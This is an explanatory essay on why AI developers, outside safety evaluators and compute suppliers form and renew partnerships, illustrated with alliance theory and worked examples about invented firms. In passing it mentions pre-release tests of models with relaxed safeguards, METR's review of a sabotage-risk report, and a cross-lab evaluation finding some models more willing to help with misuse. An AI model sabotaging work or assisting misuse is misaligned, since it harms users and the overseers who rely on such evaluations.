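# How AI Firms Form and Repeat Safety-Testing and Compute Partnerships

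## What counts as a partnership between AI firms, and when is it repeated?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train them rely on outside organisations to test the models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to sell or rent them much of the computing power the models need. These partnerships tend to be repeated, as when a tester examines a company's next model or a cloud provider announces a bigger deal with the same company. Sociologists and economists have long studied why firms return to earlier partners, mostly in older industries such as car-making. Applying their work to AI requires a clear definition of a partnership and a way to tell when a second announcement counts as a second deal.

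### Who needs what from whom

A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. A compute supplier sells or leases computing power to developers in the form of chips, cloud capacity or data centres. One company can have two of these roles. Google, for example, trains its own models and rents computing capacity to a rival.

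Developers test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, gives three reasons for also using outside evaluators: to confirm a safety claim, to check it by an independent method, and to add expertise that the developer lacks. Evaluators in turn need developers, because only a developer can give access to its unreleased models. The evaluator METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have supplied access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

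Organisational theorists use the term resource dependence for one organisation's need for something that another controls and that is hard to get elsewhere. AI developers and compute suppliers depend on each other in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. A developer that lost its compute would therefore be unable to train its next model or serve its current customers. The supplier gets a large customer and often a product to resell. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and estimates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of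 each dollar. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and compete with it.

### Ties, dyads and networks

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on strategic alliances, particularly *Where Do Interorganizational Networks Come From?* (Gulati and Gargiulo, 1999), a study of 166 large American, European and Japanese organisations in new materials, industrial automation and automotive products. The study treats an alliance as voluntary cooperation in which organisations exchange, share or jointly develop something significant, and so commit themselves to each other for some time. An alliance can take any legal form from a joint venture to an arm's-length contract.

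A tie is a working relationship that two organisations have both agreed to. A dyad is any pair of organisations, whether or not they have a tie. The distinction matters because any explanation of who works with whom must also account for the many pairs that never do. A group of *n* organisations contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dyads, so the 62 new-materials companies in the study make 1,891. A network is a set of organisations and all the ties among them. A repeated tie is a new agreement between two organisations that have already worked together.

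Gulati and Gargiulo distinguish three ways existing ties can influence new ones. In relational embeddedness, two organisations' past dealings with each other affect whether they deal again. In structural embeddedness, the influence comes from partners they share, and in positional embeddedness, it comes from each organisation's place in the whole network.

They recorded only alliances that organisations had formed and left out those reported as probable, and the same rule can be applied to AI firms. Under that rule, Anthropic's talks with the AI company Hugging Face about outside evaluation, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* mentioned in October 2026, did not yet count as an evaluation tie.

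### Forms of testing partnership

The lightest form is testing a public model. Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model through its API, the interface that lets one program call another, and publish the answers. This becomes a tie only when the developer agrees to contribute something, such as free use or the removal of a safety filter.

Testing before release always needs the developer's agreement. The evaluator receives a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in preparation, and runs its own tests on it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints, some internal results, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in a limited period before its release,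 according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted gives 20 or more as the number often necessary.

In a risk-report review, the evaluator examines the developer's argument that a model is safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted text, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement where outsiders lacked the infrastructure to repeat an experiment. Before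 releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its method for estimating what a malicious user could train the model to do, and changed the method in response.

An embedded evaluator has nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee, and usually works in the developer's offices. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed, flexible and continuous terms, and recommends continuous ones. Continuous terms can lower a count of repeat partnerships, because an arrangement with no end date gives the two sides fewer occasions to decide whether to renew it.

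Two developers can also test each other, which makes each company both developer and evaluator in a single partnership. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies in a model, on four public OpenAI models, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publishing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) published its results the same day.

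The written terms differ as much as the tests. OpenAI's published contract extracts require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers all its evaluators payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result, and some decline. Reuters reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators and that only those in the first need approval to publish, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions from those in the upper two. OpenAI also recruits individual specialists to try out its models, but these arrangements are not ties between organisations.

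### Forms of compute partnership

Under a cloud contract, the developer rents capacity in data centres that the supplier owns and runs. Large contracts often include a take-or-pay term, which requires a minimum payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and make up any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Other cloud contracts are much easier to end. SpaceX, which merged with the developer xAI in 2026, rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026).

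A chip lease lets the developer use particular machines for a fixed term, while someone else may provide the building and the power. Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom in this way, and neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

In the remaining form, the supplier invests in the developer and the developer commits to buying from the supplier. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* covered this as one story, but counting by dyads gives two ties, Anthropic with Microsoft and Anthropic with Nvidia.

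### Four meanings of "expanded partnership"

Companies and journalists use "expanded partnership" for at least four different events. A renewal continues an agreement that would otherwise end. An enlargement adds more of the same thing to an agreement that is still running. A new agreement has existing partners work together on a different subject. Delivery under an old contract fulfills what the partners already agreed to, even if they announce it as new.

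From here on, a partnership counts as repeated only when both sides make a new decision. Each organisation must have been legally free to refuse, and each must have agreed to something that no earlier contract required of it. A developer with nowhere else to buy chips still makes a decision when it signs again, whatever its motives.

Work delivered under an existing agreement never counts as a new partnership or a repeat of one. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, and it later tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That test carried out the existing agreement with Anthropic, although FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* treated it as a milestone, which it may have been for the science. METR's two review documents on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report are also part of a single engagement,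 in which they cover successive drafts.

A new agreement between the same firms on a new subject counts as a repeated partnership. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in 2026, when the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Such cases are worth recording separately, because success in selling software together is weak evidence of how well one partner will inspect the other.

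A renewal counts as a repeat partnership if both sides sign again, but not if the contract renews automatically or neither side uses its right to cancel. An enlargement counts if the two sides negotiated it, but not if one of them used an existing option. For instance, Amazon holds an option to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic, and using it would not count because the decision is Amazon's alone. Verdict reported that Anthropic and SpaceX extended their May 2026 deal to a second data centre within the same month. That extension counts because both companies had to agree to it, though they can have learned very little about each other in a few weeks.

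### The rule applied to an invented pair

Suppose Tarnside, an imaginary developer, and Kestrow, an imaginary cloud company, make five announcements over four years. The looser rule in the last column counts every announcement of further work together.

| Year | What the companies announce | What has happened | Repeat under the rule? | Repeat under a looser rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new partnership | They sign a three-year cloud contract, with an option for Tarnside to take more capacity at a set price | No, first tie | No, first tie |
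| 2 | The "next phase" | Kestrow opens the data centre that the contract specified | No, delivery | Yes |
| 2 | An "expanded partnership" | Tarnside uses its option | No, one side's decision | Yes |
| 3 | A "broader partnership" | They sign a separate agreement to design a chip together | Yes, new subject | Yes |
| 4 | An "extended partnership" | The cloud contract ends and both sign for three more years | Yes, renewal | Yes |

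The strict rule gives two repeats and the looser version gives four. Counting only cloud capacity gives one. If the first contract had contained no option and the companies had negotiated the extra capacity separately, the strict count would rise to three. Companies seldom publish their contracts, so outsiders often cannot tell whether extra capacity came from an option or a new negotiation, and the count for real pairs may have to be a range. Dollar totals do not settle the count either. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026 are worth up to $120.5 billion, but outsiders cannot tell from that total how many times the two companies decided to continue.

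The looser rule's main fault is that it overcounts repeat partnerships when contracts are long. A ten-year agreement produces openings, milestones and payments, each with its own press release, so two firms that made one decision to work together look as if they partnered repeatedly. Under the strict rule, two firms that are happy with their partnership still score zero in the fifth year of a ten-year contract, so a low count is hard to interpret without knowing the contract's length.

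### Why repetition matters

Repeat partnerships could be good for safety because a returning evaluator already knows something about the developer's systems and may have earned enough trust to see more. When METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risks of automating research, it drew on some non-public information from a previous review. Despite this familiarity, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

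Repeat partnerships could also do harm. Reuters found that about 80% of the at least $518 billion Anthropic expects to spend on infrastructure over a decade is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A buyer in that position may stay with a supplier it would no longer choose. Evaluators might scrutinize their partners less strictly. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, but that it stood by its conclusions.

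A limited choice of evaluators can explain some repeat partnerships, even without trust or capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, which often focus on different areas. A developer that commissioned five separate studies from these four would have to use at least one of them more than once, whatever it thought of their work.

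## Why would an organisation return to a partner it already knows?

Suppose the three-year cloud contract between Tarnside, the imaginary developer, and Kestrow, the imaginary cloud company, is about to end. A newcomer offers Tarnside similar capacity, but Tarnside signs with Kestrow again. Its managers may trust Kestrow after three years of good service, or they may expect Kestrow to treat them well because it wants the next contract too. Tarnside may be unable to get enough chips anywhere else, or its managers may have renewed without considering another supplier.

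Sociologists have mostly explained repeat partnerships by trust, economists by calculation, and scholars of power by dependence. Habit appears as an explanation in research on how much information managers can handle. An outsider who sees only that Tarnside and its supplier signed again cannot tell which explanation is right. But the explanations have different implications for the contract's terms and for what Tarnside would do if a better supplier came along.

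### Trust and information

A firm looking for a partner usually knows too little about the candidates. Gulati and Gargiulo point out that it cannot easily find out what another organisation needs or does well, because much of this information stays confidential until the two work together. The firm also cannot be sure how a partner will behave. The partner may contribute less than it promised, or use what it learns to damage the firm's interests.

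Past dealings reduce both kinds of uncertainty and help firms notice opportunities. Gulati and Gargiulo interviewed 153 managers involved in alliance decisions at 11 multinational corporations. One manager explained that existing partners knew about many of the company's projects from the start, so the two sides could discuss a new alliance early. Another called past partners one of the most important sources of timely information about possible alliances. Relational embeddedness, the influence of two organisations' own past dealings, therefore includes early access to information as well as a good opinion of the other side.

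This line of research builds on the work of the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, ranks the information that people use to judge a possible partner. A general reputation for reliability is useful, but the word of a trusted person who has dealt with the partner is better, and one's own experience is better still. Granovetter gives four reasons for preferring one's own experience:

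- It is cheap.
- It is richer and more detailed than other information, and one knows that it is accurate.
- A partner who hopes for more business has a financial reason to behave well.
- Business relations that continue often become social relations too, in which people expect trust and would feel wronged by cheating.

Granovetter's account covers more than trust, because the financial reason belongs to the calculation explanation. The social reason is the most distinctive, and Granovetter illustrates it with two fires. Strangers in a burning theatre may stampede, because nobody can be sure that the others will walk out calmly. Members of a family in a burning house do not trample each other, because each trusts the others. The same person could behave either way, so the trust comes from the relationship rather than anyone's character. Kestrow might likewise be dependable towards Tarnside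 and careless towards another customer. If the trust rests on particular people at the two companies, it should also weaken when they leave, even if the companies' interests stay the same.

Granovetter argued against two other explanations of why fraud does not overwhelm business life. Some economists credited contracts and other arrangements that make cheating costly, which he considered a substitute for trust, not a source of it. Others credited a general morality. He accepted that this morality exists but thought it mainly explained cases like the traveller who leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home. Most business partners, by contrast, have a history together or know people in common.

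If trust does build up, it should also affect contracts. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, argues against analysing each alliance as if the partners had no history, and finds that repeated alliances less often involve shared ownership.

### A worked example of learning

A simple calculation shows how experience alone can favour an old partner. Suppose each supplier has a fixed probability *q* of delivering a good result, unknown to the customer. Before any dealings, the customer considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), so a newcomer's expected reliability is 0.5.

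For a given *q*, the chance of *n* good results in a row is *q*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *q*, this chance is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 good results in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next result will be good, after *n* good results and no bad ones:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After three good dealings, Kestrow therefore scores 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose a good result is worth *V* to Tarnside if it comes from Kestrow and *W* if it comes from the newcomer, and a failure is worth nothing. The expected value of a dealing is then 0.8*V* with Kestrow and 0.5*W* with the newcomer, so Tarnside should prefer the newcomer only if *W* is more than 1.6 times *V*.

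The first few dealings affect a partner's score most. The first good dealing raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, while the tenth raises it by less than 0.01. A newcomer that offers twice the value is the better choice however long the partner's record. If Kestrow has three good dealings and then a bad one, its score falls to 4/6, or 0.67, the same as after a single good dealing, and the newcomer needs to offer only 1.33 times the value.

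The old partner's advantage grows if failures do harm. Suppose a failed deal loses Tarnside as much as a successful deal with Kestrow gains it. The expected value of Kestrow is then 0.8*V* − 0.2*V* = 0.6*V*, and a successful deal with the newcomer must be worth 2.2*V* to match it. A firm that hands over confidential material, such as a developer letting an evaluator test an unreleased model, might reasonably be slower to change partners than a firm buying office furniture.

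The old partner's advantage depends on several assumptions. It disappears if someone whom Tarnside trusts completely reports three good dealings with the newcomer, because both suppliers then score 0.8. The example also assumes that all work is equally difficult, although good service on a small contract may be a poor guide to service on a much larger one. Finally, the example covers only the next deal. Trying a newcomer gives the customer information for later decisions, so a customer that plans ahead may offer the newcomer a small trial contract even when that contract has a lower expected value.

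A customer that never runs such trials can stay with the worse supplier indefinitely. If Kestrow succeeds 80% of the time and the newcomer would succeed 95% of the time, three good dealings with Kestrow may keep Tarnside from ever discovering the difference. Fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Uzzi suggests that something like this happens in practice. In *Social structure and competition in interfirm networks* (1997), he studied 23 entrepreneurial firms and found that close relationships saved time and helped firms adapt, but that these benefits rise only up to a threshold. Past it, close relationships can cut a firm off from information outside its network and leave it exposed to sudden shocks. The threshold may be quite different for a company that buys data-centre capacity.

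The calculation also assumes that no supplier behaves well just to cheat later. A fraudster with three good dealings would score 0.8, the same as an honest partner. Granovetter recognises that the more completely one person trusts another, the more the other can gain by betrayal. An embezzler, for example, needs a position of trust to get access to money. Trust within a group can also make larger frauds possible. Granovetter describes the owner of a diamond company who cheated a finance firm with invoices for fake sales, which required the help of the company's accounting staff. A good record is therefore more reassuring when the partner would also lose something by cheating.

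### Calculation

Partners often want things from each other that they cannot put into an enforceable contract. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) explains that a court can enforce only terms that the parties specified in advance and that an outsider can check afterwards. The contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers ran to 1,700 pages, yet the two sides still relied on informal agreements for important matters. A developer and an evaluator can write down the number of days of access to a model, but it is much harder to specify how helpful the developer's engineers must be when a test does not run.

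A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings. It can cover matters that only the two partners can observe. Since no court will enforce it, it lasts only if each side expects to lose more from the end of the relationship than it would gain by breaking its word.

*Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) illustrates the idea with a game devised by the economist David Kreps. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If the first refuses, both receive 0. If the first trusts and the second honours it, both receive 1. If the second betrays the first, the second receives 2 and the first loses 1. In a single game the second player gains by betrayal, so the first should refuse, and both receive 0 instead of 1. If they expect to play again, they can do better by cooperating unless someone cheats,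 after which they never cooperate again.

The general condition for cooperation depends on three per-period payoffs and a discount factor. Let *c* be the payoff from cooperating, *d* the payoff from cheating once, and *p* the payoff in every period after the relationship breaks down, where *d* > *c* > *p*. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is today's value of one unit of payoff in the next period. It is low when a firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next period.

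A firm that always cooperates receives *c* + *δc* + *δ*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *δ*). A firm that cheats now receives *d* once and *p* from then on, a total of *d* + *δp*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if

*c*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *d* + *δp*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *c* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*d* + *δp*. Rearranging this gives

*δ* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. Gibbons and Henderson express the same condition with an interest rate *r*, which must be below (*c* − *p*)/(*d* − *c*).

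With payoffs of 3 for cooperating, 5 for cheating and 1 in each round after cooperation breaks down, the lowest discount factor that supports cooperation is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these payoffs well known through computer tournaments between programs playing repeated games.

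| Situation | Cooperate (*c*) | Cheat once (*d*) | After a break (*p*) | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheating becomes more profitable | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The fallback improves | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The fallback is as good as cooperating | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.00, so cooperation fails |

A better outside partner can raise *p*, because a firm with an alternative loses less when the old relationship ends. Extra choice normally helps a buyer, but it also makes the buyer's promises less believable. Baker and colleagues reach a similar result for relationships inside a company. If the parties can fall back on an ordinary market transaction after someone breaks a promise, they may be unable to sustain any worthwhile informal agreement, even when the market transaction is mediocre.

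Gibbons and Henderson also consider partners who can cooperate fully or partly. If the gain from cheating varies, such partners may cooperate fully in ordinary periods and partly when the temptation is strong, instead of ending their cooperation. In a chip shortage, for example, Kestrow might stop giving Tarnside extra capacity as a favour, and Tarnside might accept this because it expects the favours to resume. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002) centres its theory on this kind of adjustment, treating relationships as a way for firms to adapt to events as they happen.

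The rule of never cooperating again is also harsher than real partners may want. A late delivery might be an accident, and a partner who assumes every accident is cheating will end some good relationships. According to *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships*, much earlier research treated the chance of future dealings as fixed, though it depends partly on what the partners agree to punish.

In this explanation, partners behave well because they expect further deals. If both sides know which deal will be the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so each expects the other to cheat. That removes the reason to behave well in the deal before, and so on back to the first. For this reason Gibbons and Henderson prefer the word "assurance" to "trust". A partner who behaves well only to avoid a penalty may stop when the penalty disappears.

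Calculation explains why partners behave well, but it does not by itself explain why a firm would prefer an old partner to a new one. A newcomer with the same payoffs and an equally long expected future would have just as much reason to cooperate. Gibbons and Henderson offer a possible answer by distinguishing whether others believe a promise (credibility) from whether they understand it (clarity). A firm could in principle gain credibility at once, but clarity often takes time. The drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave almost like academics, and it took years to work out what that meant in practice. The car-maker Toyota asks its production-line workers to solve problems that nobody can list in advance.

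These examples come from inside companies, but separate organisations face the same difficulty. An evaluator and a developer may need several projects to agree on what counts as a reasonable redaction or a serious finding. If they part, each must work this out again with a new partner. Until then, each may struggle to tell whether the new partner's unexpected action is a misunderstanding or an attempt to take advantage.

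### Resource dependence

A firm may return to a partner it neither likes nor trusts because the partner controls something it needs. Most later work on this subject uses a definition of dependence from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B, whether or not A ever tries, and says this power equals B's dependence on A.

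Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so the same company can dominate one partner and give way to another. Events outside the relationship can also change the balance of power. Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, the befriended child needs the original playmate less. The original playmate then gives in more often, despite having done nothing differently. Tarnside would be in the original playmate's position if several other developers began competing for Kestrow's capacity.

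Emerson separates how strongly two sides are bound together from how unequal they are. Cohesion is the average of their dependence on each other, and a power advantage is the difference. If Tarnside and Kestrow each score 8 out of 10 for dependence, their cohesion is 8 and neither has an advantage. If Tarnside scores 8 and Kestrow scores 2, their cohesion is 5 and Kestrow has an advantage of 6. The companies might sign again in either case, but in the second Kestrow could demand much better terms.

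Dependence also affects the cooperation condition, which each side has to meet separately. A company with no good alternative has a low payoff after a break (*p*), which gives it a strong reason to keep its promises. Suppose Tarnside and Kestrow each receive 3 from cooperating and 5 from breaking a promise. After a break, Tarnside would receive 1, while Kestrow could easily find other customers and would still receive 2.8. Tarnside will cooperate at any discount factor of 0.5 or more, but Kestrow needs at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.8), or about 0.91, so the more powerful company is more likely to break an informal promise.

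Emerson expects the weaker side to try to change its position, and describes four ways the relationship can become more equal. The weaker side can learn to want the resource less, or it can find other sources. In Emerson's example, house-builders who all borrow from one lender are ready to welcome another. The weaker side can also make itself more valuable to the stronger side, for instance by giving it status, or join with others who depend on the same party, as workers do in a trade union. A dependent customer may therefore keep returning to a partner while it looks for ways to depend on it less.

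Sometimes the weaker side changes its attitude instead. Emerson uses the term "cost reduction" for a change in values that makes a stronger party's demands less painful to meet, though the imbalance can remain. If this happens in companies, managers with only one possible supplier may come to sincerely describe it as a valued partner. Friendly statements in a press release are therefore weak evidence that trust explains a repeated partnership.

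Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) apply these ideas to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*. As Jaquette explains for students in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, they hold that one organisation depends on another when the resource it needs is important, the other organisation has discretion over who gets it, and there are few alternatives. Electricity is essential to almost every organisation, but an electricity company usually cannot refuse to supply a customer, so it gains little power from the customer's need.

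A resource can also be a very small part of an organisation's costs and still be critical, if the organisation could not function without it (Nienhüser, 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). By this measure, a developer depends much more on compute than on outside testing, because it can release a model without an evaluator's report unless a law or a customer requires one.

The textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* arranges the options for an organisation that depends on another along a range, from keeping several suppliers, through alliances and shared directors, to buying the other company outright. The later options bring more stability but less freedom. General Motors, which once relied on Fisher Body for its car bodies, might have reduced Fisher's power by developing other suppliers, though this is often difficult when a product is specialised.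 A dependent firm can also give in to a powerful partner, but Nienhüser warns that the partner may conclude that pressure works and ask for more. The firm's terms could then get worse from one contract to the next.

Gulati and Gargiulo argue that a firm's needs may explain why it looks for a partner without explaining which one it chooses. A developer that needs chips could in principle buy them from any supplier that has enough. Dependence explains a return to the same supplier only if there are few others, or if the first deal made it hard to switch. The economist Oliver Williamson emphasised the second possibility, writing about money, time and effort that a firm cannot easily transfer to another partner. If Tarnside spends a year adapting its software to Kestrow's chips, its dependence on Kestrow comes partly from their first deal.

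Another of Nienhüser's criticisms is that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways of responding to dependence but do not explain when an organisation will choose each one. A firm that stays and a firm that leaves can therefore both seem to confirm the theory. There is also some evidence against a simple version of the theory. The textbook chapter cites research on American companies that lost a shared director through death or retirement. They rarely restored the link, and how much one company constrained the other made no difference to whether they did. Sharing a director is a much weaker connection than a supply contract, however, so this result may not apply to companies that buy essential goods from each other.

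### Habit and routine

Managers cannot compare every possible partner each time a contract ends. Nienhüser cites the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to solve complex problems and handle information. Managers can cope with these limits by following a simple rule, such as renewing every contract unless something has gone wrong. The rule may be sensible when they adopt it, but it becomes a habit when they keep following it without checking whether it still makes sense.

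The learning example shows how automatic renewal differs from a considered preference for a known partner. Suppose a good result from Kestrow is worth 10 to Tarnside, and one from the newcomer is worth 18. Kestrow has three good dealings behind it, so its expected value is 8, while the newcomer's is 9. Managers who did this calculation would switch, but those who renew automatically would stay with Kestrow because they would never look at the newcomer's offer.

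Habit can also make a firm react too strongly to a failure. After ten good dealings Kestrow's score is 0.92, and one bad dealing would lower it only to 0.85. But if managers look for other suppliers only when something goes wrong, that one failure could prompt their first serious search in ten years. Such a firm might ignore a much better offer in a year without problems and then leave after a minor outage.

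Granovetter criticises economists' attempts to include social influences in their theories, which often treated people as following customs automatically, whether or not this served their interests. In such accounts, anyone who knows a person's social group can predict how that person will behave, and the history of a particular relationship no longer matters. This is a strong objection to the idea that firms return to old partners because it is business custom. It is weaker against a habit that two companies have formed together, since that habit is part of their history. But Granovetter also argues that people reshape their customs, partly for strategic reasons, and this applies to shared habits too. For example, a purchasing manager may defend a routine because it protects a favoured supplier.

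Outsiders can easily mistake a deliberate choice to save money for habit. Two organisations that have worked together may already have a confidentiality agreement, security approvals and staff who know whom to call, and reusing these saves money. To show that habit is the cause, researchers would need a case where a firm stayed although the savings were too small to justify it, or where nobody compared the costs. Companies rarely publish such information, and without it, people can attribute to habit any repeated partnership that the other explanations don't cover.

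### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one explanation can be true of the same partnership. A developer might depend on a supplier for chips, trust its engineers and reuse most of their last contract. Researchers can therefore learn little about the cause of repeated ties by counting them, and more by looking at what the partners do when their circumstances change.

One way to test why partners return to each other is to look at how they behave when they know a deal is their last. Partners who trust each other should still behave well, while those who cooperate only for future business have little reason to. Staff turnover is another test. Personal trust should suffer when the people who handled the relationship leave, but their departure should have little effect on a firm that stays because nobody else has enough chips.

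A search for alternatives is harder to interpret, because a dependent firm searches to escape, while a calculating firm may search only to strengthen its bargaining position. Baker and colleagues show that a supplier that owns its equipment has a reason to make its product more valuable to other buyers, even if it plans to keep selling to the same customer. How a firm uses an alternative once it has one is therefore better evidence than the search itself.

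Long contracts can hide all these differences. A developer with years left on a take-or-pay contract may stay because it must pay anyway, whatever its managers think of the supplier. Its motives are easiest to observe when a contract ends or when it needs more capacity than it has agreed to buy. The table shows the behaviour to expect at those times if each explanation applied alone.

| Explanation | Contract terms | Search for alternatives | When a better partner appears |
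|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and information | Fewer formal protections as good dealings accumulate | Declines with experience, apart from small trials of newcomers | The firm stays unless the offer is good enough to outweigh its doubts about the newcomer |
| Calculation | Formal terms for what a court can check, and informal promises backed by the prospect of more business | Continues, because each side needs to know its fallback | Informal cooperation may weaken even before the firm leaves, and the firm switches if the new relationship is worth more |
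| Resource dependence | Terms favour the less dependent side and may get worse for the other | The dependent side searches hard and may try to produce the resource itself | The dependent side moves some or all of its business, or uses the offer to demand better terms |
| Habit and routine | Copied from the last contract, even if conditions have changed | Little or none until something goes wrong | The firm does not respond until a failure or new management prompts a review |

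## How do shared partners and network position steer who works with whom?

Trust, calculation, dependence and habit can each explain why Tarnside returns to Kestrow, but not how two companies with no history come to sign a first contract. Researchers have looked for an explanation in each company's existing ties to other firms. A shared partner can introduce two companies, and a company with many ties attracts offers from firms it has never dealt with. A company may also have reason to seek out distant firms, because they know things that its usual partners do not.

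### Shared partners

Structural embeddedness often works through referrals from a shared partner. A manager at one company told Gulati and Gargiulo that when the company's skills did not suit a project, a partner might suggest an organisation the company had never heard of. The partner was also vouching for that organisation's reliability, and the company took such suggestions very seriously when they came from a long-standing partner.

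In the learning example, Kestrow scored 0.8 and an unknown newcomer 0.5, but a fully trusted report of three good dealings raised the newcomer's score to 0.8. If Tarnside thinks there is an even chance that a shared partner's report is worthless, the newcomer scores halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. To win the contract, the newcomer then has to offer 1.23 times the value Kestrow offers, instead of 1.6 times. Even a half-trusted referral therefore removes more than half of Kestrow's advantage.

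Shared partners can also discourage cheating, because each side expects them to hear about it. Gulati and Gargiulo call this reputational lock-in. In the cooperation example, with *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, a firm needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to cooperate. Suppose the firm also has a tie worth *s* per period with a shared partner, who will end that tie on hearing of any cheating. The condition becomes

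*δ* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p* + *s*)

One shared partner (*s* = 1) lowers the minimum discount factor that supports cooperation from 0.5 to 0.4, and two lower it to 0.33.

All this assumes the shared partner hears an accurate account. Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, reports that networks in which everybody knows everybody are as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination as with trust. An evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality may also be unable to warn others that the developer withheld access.

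Two firms with the same partners may also be rivals, in which case shared partners should make a tie between them less likely. Gulati and Gargiulo acknowledge this possibility, but in their three industries shared partners made an alliance more likely. Gaonkar and Mele (2021), in *A model of inter-organizational network formation*, reached a similar result for venture capital firms that invested together in medical-device start-ups. In their model, chance brings two firms together, and each works out what it would gain from a tie. Firm A's gain from a tie with firm B is

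*α*₀ + *α*₁ × (same type) + *β* × (B's number of ties) + 2*γ* × (number of shared partners)

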